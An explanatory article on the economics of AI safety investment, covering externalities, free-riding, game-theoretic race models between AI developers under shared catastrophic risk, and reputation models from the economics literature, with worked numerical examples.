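# Why competing AI developers may underinvest in shared safety work

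## What shared safety work is, and what counts as too little of it

AI safety work is research and engineering meant to prevent AI systems from causing harm through malfunction, misuse or a loss of human control. Much of it happens at the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies compete for customers, investors and researchers, and the people, money and chips they put into safety can't be used to make the next model stronger. Some safety work also helps competitors that did not fund it, and economists expect markets to supply too little of anything with that property. Whether AI developers do too little safety work depends on what counts as safety work and what "too little" means.

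### Three kinds of work

Capability work lets AI systems do more, or do the same things faster or more cheaply. Examples include training a larger model and rewriting the software that runs a model so that each answer costs less.

Private safety work mostly benefits the firm that does it. For example, a company may build a filter to block dangerous requests to its own chatbot, tailored to that product's users and rules. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes a travel agency's chatbot that offers customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency can use its own data to train out the fault, but this doesn't improve its rivals' chatbots.

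Shared safety work lowers risk for other developers and the public as well as for whoever pays for it. Examples include a published alignment method, which is a technique for making models behave as their developers intend, and a free, open-source set of tests for dangerous abilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which AI scientists drew up around a conference that year, includes work of this type. It compares the work to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange while competing for the same orders.

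Many projects have both private and shared benefits. Suppose a company tests whether its new model would help an attacker break into a computer network. The company can use the result to decide whether to release the model, which is a private benefit. The benefit stays almost entirely private unless the company publishes the test, so that every other developer can run it and learn from it. Even the chatbot filter has some outside benefit, because the people it protects from misuse may have no connection to the company.

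Safety and capability work overlap too. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues sort safety activities by how easily they can be separated from capability gains. Incident response plans, tools for detecting harmful content and shutdown mechanisms are fairly easy to separate. Technical alignment research and reliability improvements are not, since a more reliable model is also a better product. A budget line marked "safety" can therefore include both kinds of work.

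Some safety results also last longer than others. A patch for one model's weakness may be useless once the company replaces that model, while safety knowledge continues to lower risk in the models a developer trains next. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes this lasting effect in a mathematical model of AI development. In the paper's illustrative scenario, a year of safety research cuts the monthly rate of catastrophe at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been. The figure is not a measurement of any real laboratory, but it shows why an early finding can be worth more than a patch that costs the same.

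### Externalities, public goods and free-riding

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the party who chose the action. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault. Such a fault endangers buyers, who can sue or choose another make next time, but also pedestrians, who are not the company's customers. A firm that counts only its own revenue and legal bills will give too little weight to pedestrians' safety.

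A public good is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and from which others cannot easily be excluded. Fish in the open ocean are not a public good because, although they are hard to fence off, each catch leaves fewer for the next boat. A paywalled academic journal is not one either, since it can serve any number of readers but shuts out those who do not pay. Blomquist and colleagues give a stable climate as an example of a public good, and a published safety finding comes close. The researchers and chips that produced the finding are not public goods, because a laboratory that hires a researcher takes that person away from everyone else.

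Free-riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it. Research is prone to free-riding because the cost comes first and is the same however many people later use the result. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) applies this argument to exploratory safety research, saying we should "strongly suspect" an undersupply because the work has a fixed upfront cost and large benefits for people who didn't pay for it. This is an inference from the nature of the work, like the usual argument for public research grants, and it doesn't show how large any shortfall is.

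### Four firms and one project

In an invented example, four firms could all use the result of a safety project that costs 1, and each would gain 0.4 from it, say through fewer accidents. A firm that paid for the project alone would end up 0.6 worse off, so no firm pays. Yet the four together would gain 1.6. If they split the cost evenly, each would pay 0.25 and come out 0.15 ahead.

The even split is fragile, though, because each firm would rather leave and let the others carry on. If one firm drops out and the other three continue, each of the three pays 0.33 and is still 0.07 ahead, while the firm that left is 0.4 ahead. If a second firm also leaves, the remaining two would have to pay 0.5 each for a gain of 0.4, so the project ends. A contract among the firms could prevent this, provided that none of them refuses to sign in the hope that the others will fund the project without it.

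Free-riding does not always stop a project. If one firm were large enough to gain 1.2 from it, that firm would pay the whole cost and the others would benefit for free. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for parties with enough at stake to supply a public good whatever anyone else does. They are referring to powerful states, but a dominant company could be in the same position.

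So far only the firms' own gains have counted. Now let people outside the firms gain as well, and compare three projects that each cost 1:

| Project | Gain to each firm | Gain to all four firms | Gain to the public | Total gain | Worth funding for the four firms jointly? | Worth funding for society? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.6 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 | No | Yes |
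| C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | No | No |

No single firm would fund any of these projects. Neglecting project A is underinvestment by either standard, because it leaves both the firms and the public worse off. Even if all four firms agreed to act together, they would not fund project B, because the industry as a whole would lose 0.2 on it. It will go ahead only if a grant, a law or the threat of damages brings the public's gain into the decision, though a company that cares about more than profit might also take that gain into account. Leaving project C undone is the right choice, even though it is safety work.

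Underinvestment means spending less than a stated benchmark, which can be the level best for all developers jointly or the level best for society. Gan uses the joint benchmark, which sets the same research share for every laboratory to maximise their combined payoff. Gan notes that this is not the social optimum because it leaves out consumers' gains and potential losses to people outside the laboratories.

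In Tsoy's model, one provider supplies an AI model to several competing firms, and both the provider and the firms can pay for extra safety training. Tsoy compares this spending with two benchmarks and finds that whether it is too low depends on who does it. The competing firms generally spend more than would maximise the industry's total profit. Fewer accidents lower a firm's costs and let it take sales from rivals, but those sales are no net gain to the industry. When the firms' products are close enough substitutes, their spending also exceeds the level that maximises "market welfare", which is industry profit plus consumers' gains from the products. With four firms, Tsoy's condition is a substitutability above two-thirds, on a scale from zero to one.

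The provider's safety training, by contrast, helps all its customers at once, but the provider recovers only part of that benefit through its fees, so it may invest too little. Suppose that it has half the bargaining power, that it charges by subscription, and that 100 of its examples are only as useful for the customers' tasks as 10 of their own. As long as the customers still do some training themselves, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider collects about a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. By the industry's own standard, then, firms can do too much of the safety work that benefits only themselves and too little of the work that benefits many firms. Tsoy's model covers errors such as toxic language and bad advice but excludes catastrophes, and its main measure of market welfare leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents.

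### Why capability work has an advantage

Capability work shows results soon. A new model scores higher on a public test, the company releases it, and revenue follows. When safety work succeeds, the result is often an accident that did not happen, which is hard to show investors or customers. Askell and colleagues point out that buyers cannot judge the safety of aviation software for themselves and will find complex AI models just as hard to judge. Buyers who cannot tell a safer system from a riskier one will not pay more for it.

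Capability work also has a rank-based payoff, meaning that the reward depends on a firm's position relative to its rivals rather than on its absolute result. A model that would have led the market in spring may earn little in autumn if two competitors have passed it. Safety work that slows a firm down therefore costs it some of that reward, in addition to the money spent on the work.

Suppose the four firms compete for a prize worth 4 and each starts with a one-in-four chance, so each expects to win 1 on average. If one firm moves its engineers to the safety project, its chance drops to 15 percent and its expected winnings to 0.6. The large firm that gained 1.2 from the project was willing to pay the full cost of 1 alone. Now it would also lose 0.4 in expected prize money, leaving it 0.2 worse off, so it gives the project up. If all four firms divert the same effort, their chances don't change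 and none of them loses expected prize money.

Competition for rank is thus a separate obstacle from the externality. The large firm would have received enough of the benefit to justify going ahead, and only the competition stopped it. Gan also distinguishes the danger that each laboratory's speed imposes on others from the contest for commercial leadership, and researchers use formal models of AI races to try to determine how much each contributes.

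It is unclear how strong the incentive to be ahead of rivals is in practice. Askell and colleagues assume that moving first brings at least a moderate advantage, but they acknowledge that it may not. A company that comes second can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait until the rules are clearer. Some studies of other markets have found that these advantages outweigh the leader's. If that were true of AI, a firm would lose less by slowing down to take care.

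### Less than capability work, or too little?

Developers spend too little on safety if one more unit of safety work would bring more than it costs, counting the gains to everyone the chosen benchmark includes. Spending less on safety than on capability does not prove this. An airline spends more on fuel than on maintenance, but that alone does not show that its aircraft are unsafe. Similarly, a company that spends a great deal on new models and nothing on project C has made no mistake by leaving C unfunded.

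A large safety budget doesn't show that a developer does enough shared safety work. A developer could devote half its budget to safety, spend all of that on filters for its own products, and leave project A undone. Figures for spending on staff, computing power and research are useful, but judging underinvestment also requires an estimate of what the missing work would have been worth to other firms and to the public, which is much harder to obtain.

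### The claim in 2019 and in 2026

The argument that competition could make AI companies underinvest in safety predates today's AI products. Askell and two colleagues, all then at OpenAI, made it in 2019. They noted that customers, liability law and regulation make companies careful in most industries, and gave reasons why each might be weak for AI. They argued that competition adds to the problem. If one company cuts its safety work to move faster, its rivals expect to fall behind and have reason to cut theirs. The companies end up in much the same positions as before, but with riskier systems. Askell and colleagues were concerned about safety falling below both benchmarks, the social optimum and the level the companies themselves would prefer.

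Askell and colleagues described the choice as a game in which each company either develops responsibly or does not, without knowing what its rival will do. In an invented example, both companies get 3 if both take care and 1 if neither does. If only one takes care, it gets 0 and its careless rival gets 4. Each company then does better by being careless, whatever its rival does. If fines or lawsuits reduce the payoff of 4 to 2, taking care becomes the better choice for any company that thinks its rival will more likely than not take care. Taking care therefore depends on both penalties and trust in this example. Askell and colleagues recommended attention to both, along with joint research on safety problems whose solutions would be widely useful.

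They argued from economic theory, without data on spending. To study a bad case, they assumed that companies are driven only by profit, but said they did not believe this of real companies. They wrote that it was "far from a foregone conclusion" that such problems would arise, or would last if they did.

Later writers have often been less guarded. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes "systematic underinvestment in safety", relative to the social optimum, to free-riding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, is more careful. It says that market dynamics "may create a mismatch" between companies' incentives and the socially optimal level of risk reduction. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread thinly, arrive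 late or are hard to trace to a source. Many harms also fall on third parties. When someone uses an AI system to make a fake intimate image of a real person, the product's price doesn't reflect the harm to the victim.

Bengio and colleagues write that competition makes the problem worse, because a company that delays a release for further testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. Governments that see AI as a strategic asset face a similar choice. Bengio and colleagues use the social benchmark and discuss risk reduction in general, including private safety work, so their passage does not establish whether developers do too little shared work by the developers' own joint standard. They are also unsure how far existing liability law will make companies pay for the harm they cause. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but Bengio and colleagues found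 only limited evidence on how well these work over the long term.

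## Models of developers racing under a common risk

Economists and AI researchers study competition between developers with simple mathematical games. In these games, a few players choose how fast to go or how careful to be, and a disaster would hurt all of them. The researcher looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no player would gain by changing its own choice alone. These models show which assumptions are enough to produce too little care, and how much the result changes when one of them changes, but they are not evidence of what companies do.

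### Trading safety for speed

Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins, so every precaution sets a team back in the race.

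Only the winner's system can cause harm. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its system has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working system and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a working system, the team's payoff depends on "enmity", which runs from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

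If none of the n teams knows how capable it or any other team is, a team that cuts its safety level slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ. Winning is worth the safety level times the enmity. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n. The gain and the loss balance when the safety level equals µ/(enmity × n). With µ at 1, full enmity and two teams, each team chooses a safety level of one-half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. If the enmity between two teams falls by half, both choose complete safety.

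A larger µ also makes the race safer, because differences in capability then have more effect on who wins, and a team gains less by skimping on precautions. When µ is close to zero, teams take no precautions.

### What rivals know about each other

Information raises the danger in this model. Take µ at 2, so that the best possible team leads the worst by twice as much as any team could gain by dropping all its precautions. With full enmity, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

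| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, because it can't win otherwise. When all capabilities are public, the winner's safety level depends on how far ahead it is. The runner-up could overtake the leader by dropping some precautions, so the leader keeps its own precautions low enough that overtaking would not be worth the risk. If the two are close in capability, the leader can take very few precautions.

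Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, trace the harm from public information to the 2013 model's extreme assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. In their own model of two competitors, a higher score improves a competitor's odds of winning but does not guarantee a win. They call the strength of this effect "decisiveness".

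When capabilities become public, competitors who learn that they are far apart compete less, while those who learn that they are close cut corners to get ahead. The danger from close races outweighs the benefit only when decisiveness is high, meaning that luck has little effect on who wins. When luck matters more, public knowledge of capabilities is often safer than private knowledge, because cutting corners does less to help a competitor win. Emery and colleagues think luck matters in real technology races, where a team can succeed through more computing power or a better method, and no single measure of performance decides the winner.

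In these models, the losers' systems can also cause harm. The race becomes more dangerous as the losers' share of the overall risk grows. Losers tend to be weaker competitors, who cut more corners. Competitors also free-ride on one another's safety effort.

### Changing the price of computing power

Governments might try to make a race safer by changing what developers pay for computing power. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines this idea in a model where each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance raises the chance of winning, but it can make a system harder to keep safe.

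When computing power costs more, identical developers buy less of it for both performance and safety. If performance and safety respond equally strongly to spending, a higher price reduces the risk of disaster only when a 1 percent gain in performance lowers safety by more than 1 percent. When it lowers safety by less, a higher price makes disaster more likely, because the lost safety work raises the risk more than the slower progress reduces it.

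Subsidies can also either raise or lower the risk. A large enough subsidy to one developer can bring the risk as close to zero as the government likes, because a developer far ahead of its rivals can be careful and still win. Smaller subsidies are less reliable. Helping a developer that is only somewhat more cautious than its rivals often reduces safety, and where better performance makes safety much harder to achieve, helping a weaker developer catch up can set off a close race. Jensen and colleagues found the equilibria numerically for chosen settings, so the results may not hold for every version of the model.

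### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

A new competitor usually brings more money and staff into a race, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of competition itself. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, isolate it by holding the industry's total resources fixed. In their model, firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. When the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and the risk of catastrophe rises.

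In the model, achieving AGI has a positive expected value for a firm, after allowing for the risk, only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race anyway. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well compete and hope to win, Dziuda explains in a summary of the research by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work.

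Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses when the number of firms passes the critical number. With few firms, according to UChicago Harris, more resources may improve safety because each firm can spend on both speed and safety. Limiting computing power could therefore make a concentrated industry more dangerous. The researchers also find that a firm can benefit from credibly committing to go slowly, because its rivals should respond by slowing down too. A publicly funded project that puts safety first could have a similar effect.

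### Watching a rival and responding

In several of these models, developers choose once and cannot react to what a rival does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that see each other's progress and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant rate whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. A disaster can happen at any moment while that firm is above it, and would permanently end both firms' profits.

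A firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. Firms are "racing" when they go at full speed and "pacing" when they keep level with the threshold. Suppose that a firm at full speed adds 2 to the growth rate of its own profit and takes 1 from its rival's, and that safety advances at half the maximum speed. What the firms do then depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make a race worth as much to the firms as the actual, changing rate does:

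- If the effective hazard is below 0.5, only racing is stable. Two firms that race instead of pacing each gain 0.5 in profit growth, which is more than the danger costs them.
- If it is above 1, racing regardless of the other firm is no longer stable. A leader that slows down alone gives up profit growth of 1, and avoiding the danger is worth more than that.
- Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are stable. Each firm would prefer that both pace, but a firm does not gain by slowing down if its rival will race anyway.

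Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with an effective hazard of 0.9, where one firm starts slightly ahead. If the leader slows until its rival catches up, and the rival never stops racing, the leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit rate. Racing from the start earns it 0.3448. The difference is small but enough to keep a profit-maximising firm in the race. If the rival would also slow down after catching up, the leader would earn more by waiting for it.

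Both firms can keep pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other stops. But companies often develop a model internally for some time before they release it, and a firm could use that time to race in secret. By the time its rival found out, the firm would have a lasting lead. When the danger is high enough, pacing can still hold however long the delay between development and release. When the danger is moderate, pacing holds only if that delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest having outside evaluators work inside the companies and track unreleased models.

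Information about rivals is harmful in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where each team chooses only once and can use the information to judge how much safety it has to give up to win. It is helpful here because a firm can respond later and use it to punish a rival that breaks away, which gives the rival less reason to do so.

In this model, safety progress does not depend on the firms, so none of them can underinvest in safety research. Faster safety progress does make pacing possible in more cases, so a shared safety project that raised the threshold more quickly would lower the danger directly and also make it easier for rivals to hold back. But in the version where risk rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing remains a possible equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

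### Separating the contest from the shared hazard

Gan uses a model of three laboratories to quantify two reasons for racing: the danger that falls on rivals and the competition for a commercial prize.

The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of the three laboratories chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research throughout the period. Safety research gets 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the future value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, every laboratory keeps a valuable business and one also wins a prize, which laboratories that finish earlier are more likely to win.

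Gan calculates how much one more month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the period, before laboratories accept it. Delay costs the industry 0.25 percent a month because later profits are worth less, so under a common rule the laboratories would accept another month if it cut the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A laboratory deciding alone bears the full cost of its own delay but counts only a third of the benefit, since the rest goes to its two rivals, so it needs a cut of 0.75 points. When delay also reduces the laboratory's chance of winning the prize, the required cut rises to 8.3 points.

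Removing these reasons separately or together gives four cases. Gan reports all the figures below except the 37 months, which follows from the model's formula for arrival dates.

| Case | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, with both reasons present | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only: each laboratory counts all the harm from its speed | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
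| Shared hazard only: speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The risk is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under the common rule. If the contest ends first, the risk falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. If laboratories first count all the harm they cause, the risk falls to 33 percent, and ending the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap and the shared hazard for 35 percent.

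The order in which the two reasons are considered matters because each strengthens the other. A laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the harm needs three times as much safety benefit to offset any gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize. Either reason alone produces a speed well below the racing speed.

### What would slow the race in Gan's model

Laboratories offset part of the benefit of more safety research by going faster. If each must raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent, it also raises the share for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, which is all that remains, by taking computing power away from customers. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, it would be 4.1 percent.

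Better safety research has a similar effect. If each month of research produced 25 percent more knowledge and the laboratories kept their old speed, the risk would fall to 63 percent. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66 percent. Better research still makes everyone safer in this model, but faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain from the improvements that Gan tests.

One laboratory's restraint achieves little. If it alone cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals slow only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction from a rule that binds all three. When a laboratory holds back slightly, its rivals slow down only if the prize is large enough compared with the business that each keeps anyway. If the prize is smaller than that, they speed up. In Gan's main case, they do not respond to a small change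 at all. A promise to go slowly therefore has a less certain effect than in UChicago Harris's account of its researchers' model.

Open publication of capability findings would bring the laboratories to the pace of the common rule. If every finding reached every laboratory at once, no laboratory could get ahead, and each one's research would move them all closer to both the benefits and the danger. Publication would have to be immediate and complete, because delayed releases and private research would restore some of the advantage of speed. Gan leaves out foreign competitors, who could also use the findings. Publishing only safety findings would not have the same effect, because a laboratory could still get ahead through private capability research.

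Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits that sets no limit on speed. The accord leaves the reasons for racing in place, so in the model it does not slow the laboratories. Audits might lead companies to do more safety research. If so, the figures for a 25 percent share suggest how much that research could help. The model does not cover problems that auditors might catch or prevent directly.

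### How far Gan's assumptions decide the result

The 18 months and the 75 percent risk come from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements. Gan assumes that racing laboratories use half their computing power for capability research, then sets how strongly the prize depends on speed so that the model reproduces that share. At that level of research, a month of delay would cut the cumulative hazard by 8.3 percentage points. Discounting and the shared hazard can explain why laboratories forgo 0.75 points of that cut. The model attributes the other 7.5 points to the contest because it includes no other reason for speed.

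The contest's large share is therefore partly built into the model, as Gan acknowledges. If real laboratories race because their leaders underestimate the danger or fear a foreign rival, fitting the model to their behaviour would count those motives as part of the contest.

The fitted value implies that a laboratory one year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 percent if all three are level. Gan does not estimate the value from market data, but researchers could check what it implies against other markets. If the contest were half as sensitive to speed, the laboratories would use only 8 percent of their computing power for capability research and the risk would be 49 percent.

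The contest's share of the gap also depends on the assumed risk at full speed. If that risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest explains 69 percent of the gap when removed first and 20 percent when removed second. The average is 44 percent, so the shared hazard becomes the larger cause. If the risk is below about 11.8 percent, discounting and the shared hazard would push laboratories past the assumed speed even without a contest.

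That last figure is close to many researchers' estimates. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent, but argues that the risk during a full-speed takeoff should be higher than a general estimate. A company whose leaders put the risk at 10 percent even at full speed could race as fast as Gan's laboratories with no prize to win.

The 69 months are also not a recommended pace, because the common rule serves the laboratories' joint payoff rather than society's, and even that payoff excludes their income from customers during the takeoff period. If the rule could delay completion by at most a year, the best possible result would be a takeoff period of 30 months and a 47 percent risk. The finding that racing laboratories go faster than they would jointly choose is more robust than any of these numbers, but it also requires that slower research reduce the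 danger by more than the extra months of exposure add.

### Developers would suffer the disaster too

Allan Dafoe, who studies AI governance, argues that a contest can make firms accept excessive risk even to themselves. This could happen even though AI developers seem to have a strong selfish reason to be careful. Unlike the owner of a polluting factory, who can live somewhere else, the head of an AI company could not escape a catastrophe that killed everyone.

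Armstrong and colleagues' model supports the reply. It assumes that every team loses everything in a disaster, and it leaves out harm to anyone outside the teams. Two equally hostile teams still face a 50 percent risk of disaster when µ is 1.

Suppose that two firms are equally likely to be the first to build a powerful AI system, and that the system has a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster. The winner gains 10 if there is no disaster, and each firm loses 20 if there is one. On average, the winner loses 2 and its rival loses 8. Both firms would be better off if neither built the system, but a firm that expects its rival to go ahead would still rather win.

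A worse disaster does not change that preference. If each firm would lose 200 in the disaster, the winner can expect to lose 74 and the loser 80, so winning is still better by 6. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds the same effect in a model where two players decide when to deploy a system. The catastrophe harms both players whoever deploys, so the harm cancels out of the choice between acting and waiting. Tan concludes that a greater danger does not deter the race and widens the range of cases in which players deploy at an expected loss. The remedies in this model are making the deploying firm legally liable and sharing the winner's prize.

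The cancellation depends on the rival going ahead whatever the firm does. In the example, a firm that races can expect to lose 5, the average of winning and losing. But if it holds back, there may be some chance that its rival will too, in which case neither loses anything. If a disaster costs 20, holding back is better when that chance is above 37.5 percent. If it costs 200, a chance of about 4 percent is enough. So when a firm's restraint might influence its rival, a greater danger gives the firm more reason to hold back.

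In other models too, a large enough danger can restrain developers. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a high hazard makes slowing down worthwhile for the leader even when its rival does not slow down. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint can last if the harm from unsafe AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Developers in that model choose before the race begins, while Tan's players are already racing and expect each other to continue.

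The objection therefore has some force when a developer's restraint lowers the total danger or leads others to slow down, but little when a rival will take the same risk anyway. In these models, even a careful firm counts only its own losses, so it may still accept more risk than is good for the public.

### Why the models disagree

In these models, more competitors usually mean more danger, though for different reasons. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool among firms, so each new firm makes the others smaller. In Gan's model, every laboratory keeps its own computing power, and the risk is 53 percent with two laboratories, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, however, risk can fall as teams are added. When teams know only their own capability and µ is 10, their formulas give a risk of 1.3 percent for two teams and 0.5 percent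 for five, because a larger field is more likely to include a strong team that can win without cutting corners.

A large lead makes developers more careful in the models of Armstrong and colleagues (when capabilities are public) and Jensen and colleagues. This result would favour mergers or support for the front-runner. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader's choice also depends on how far safety has fallen behind. A leader close to the safety threshold may wait for its rival to catch up, while one far above it may race forever because waiting for safety would take too long. In that model, strengthening the front-runner would not necessarily slow it down.

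The more a runner-up can earn, the less a company loses by taking time for safety. Tan assumes that the second player gets almost nothing, whereas in Gan's model the losing laboratories keep their businesses. Evidence on the profits of second-placed AI companies would help show which model is closer to the real market.

The models also differ on whether safety work slows progress. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team gives up exactly as much of its score as it gains in safety. In Gan's, laboratories can expand safety research by cutting customer service, without slowing capability research. Jensen and colleagues allow safety work to slow progress a lot or a little, or even to speed it up. They give the example of autonomous cars, which people are unlikely to buy unless they are both capable and safe. In a market like that, competing for customers gives companies a reason to spend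 more on safety, at least on fixing faults that customers can notice.

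## Models in which a firm's reputation rewards safety

In most race models, a developer that cuts corners and avoids a disaster faces no penalty for the risk it took. Developers differ only in speed, capability or resources, and nobody outside the race remembers how each one behaved. Real companies, however, deal with the same people for years. After a serious failure, customers may switch to a competitor, researchers may turn down job offers, investors may ask for better terms, and regulators may inspect the company more often. Expecting these consequences gives a company a reason to be careful, which most race models leave out.

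Economists studied this incentive long before AI companies existed, because they wanted to know why sellers keep promises that no court enforces.

### The value of future sales

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) models a market where buyers cannot check a product's quality before they pay and no government enforces promises about it. Managers care only about money. Buyers know which firm made each product and tell each other what they find, so if a firm passes off a bad product as a good one, no buyer ever again trusts it to supply more than the minimum quality.

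Even this punishment fails if competition has pushed the price of a good product down to what it costs to make. The firm then earns no profit on future sales, so it loses nothing if buyers leave, and it cheats. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for more than the minimum quality. To keep a firm honest, the price must leave enough profit on future sales to outweigh what the firm could gain by cheating once. Klein and Leffler show that such a price usually exists. At an interest rate of 5 percent, it exists unless a cheating firm would add more than 20 times its honest output.

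Fierce price competition can make a company less careful, even when customers punish every failure, because it can reduce the future profit that a good reputation would bring. A company that loses money today can still have a reputation worth protecting if it expects to profit later.

In an invented example, customers' trust brings an AI company an extra 15 a year. At an interest rate of 5 percent, that income is worth 300 today if it lasts forever. The company could save 10 a year by dropping some of its safety work, but this would create a 5 percent chance each year of a failure that customers see and blame on the company. If such a failure would make the company's reputation worthless, the expected loss is 5 percent of 300, or 15 a year. That is more than the 10 saved, so the company keeps the safety work. It would drop the work if its reputation were worth less than 200, or if the chance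 of a visible failure were below about 3.3 percent.

Some of the extra 15 a year could come from researchers who accept lower pay to work for a company they trust, or from investors who charge it less for capital, rather than from customers. Only field studies can show how much firms lose after a failure.

### When buyers find out late or not at all

Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, calculates how much extra buyers must pay to keep a seller honest. In this model, a firm's reputation is the quality of the last product it sold, and a new firm must sell at the price of the worst permitted product until it has proved its quality. The price of a good product then equals its cost plus a premium, which is the interest rate multiplied by the amount the firm would save by cheating, that is, by passing off the worst permitted product as a good one. If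 a good product costs 10 to make, the worst permitted one costs 6 and the interest rate is 5 percent per period, the premium is 0.2. An income of 0.2 per period is worth 4 today, which equals what the firm would save by cheating once.

The premium has to be larger when buyers are slow to discover a product's true quality. Shapiro gives safety features as an example of something buyers may be unable to judge even after using a product. If buyers discover the true quality only one time in ten, the premium in the example rises from 0.2 to 2. If they always discover it, but only after ten periods, the premium is about 2.5. A flaw in an AI model may take years to cause harm, or may cause harm that users blame on something else. If customers won't pay the larger premium, they will get the worse product.

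Reputation can still reward quality when buyers judge it imperfectly. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, finds that better firms end up with more customers because fewer of their customers leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in new ones. But Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, shows that this reward is incomplete because it comes late. When sellers choose their quality once and for all, they choose a lower quality than they would if buyers could see it in advance, and buyers correctly come to expect that lower quality.

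A legal minimum standard lowers the premium. If the worst permitted product cost 8 instead of 6, a cheating firm would save only 2 and the premium would halve. Customers who want high quality would pay less for it, but those who preferred the cheaper product could no longer buy it. Good reputations would lose some of their value, which may give trusted companies a reason to oppose a common rule even when they already meet it. In a review of research on enforcing incomplete contracts, MacLeod finds that repeat purchase is much more efficient for some goods and services than for others, and that better law can often increase total output.

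### Selling a name or leaving it behind

The company in the example keeps its name forever. If it could drop the name after a failure and build a new one for 60, a failure would cost it 60 instead of 300. The expected loss would be only 3 a year, and the company would cut its safety work. Klein and Leffler rule this out by assuming that a firm caught cheating cannot return to the industry under another name.

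The assumption that a firm cannot escape its record seems reasonable for the largest AI developers. A new company training a leading model would need a great deal of money and many experienced researchers, and its investors and recruits would probably recognise its founders. If a firm's past failures continue to harm it, the race models may overestimate how much it would neglect safety.

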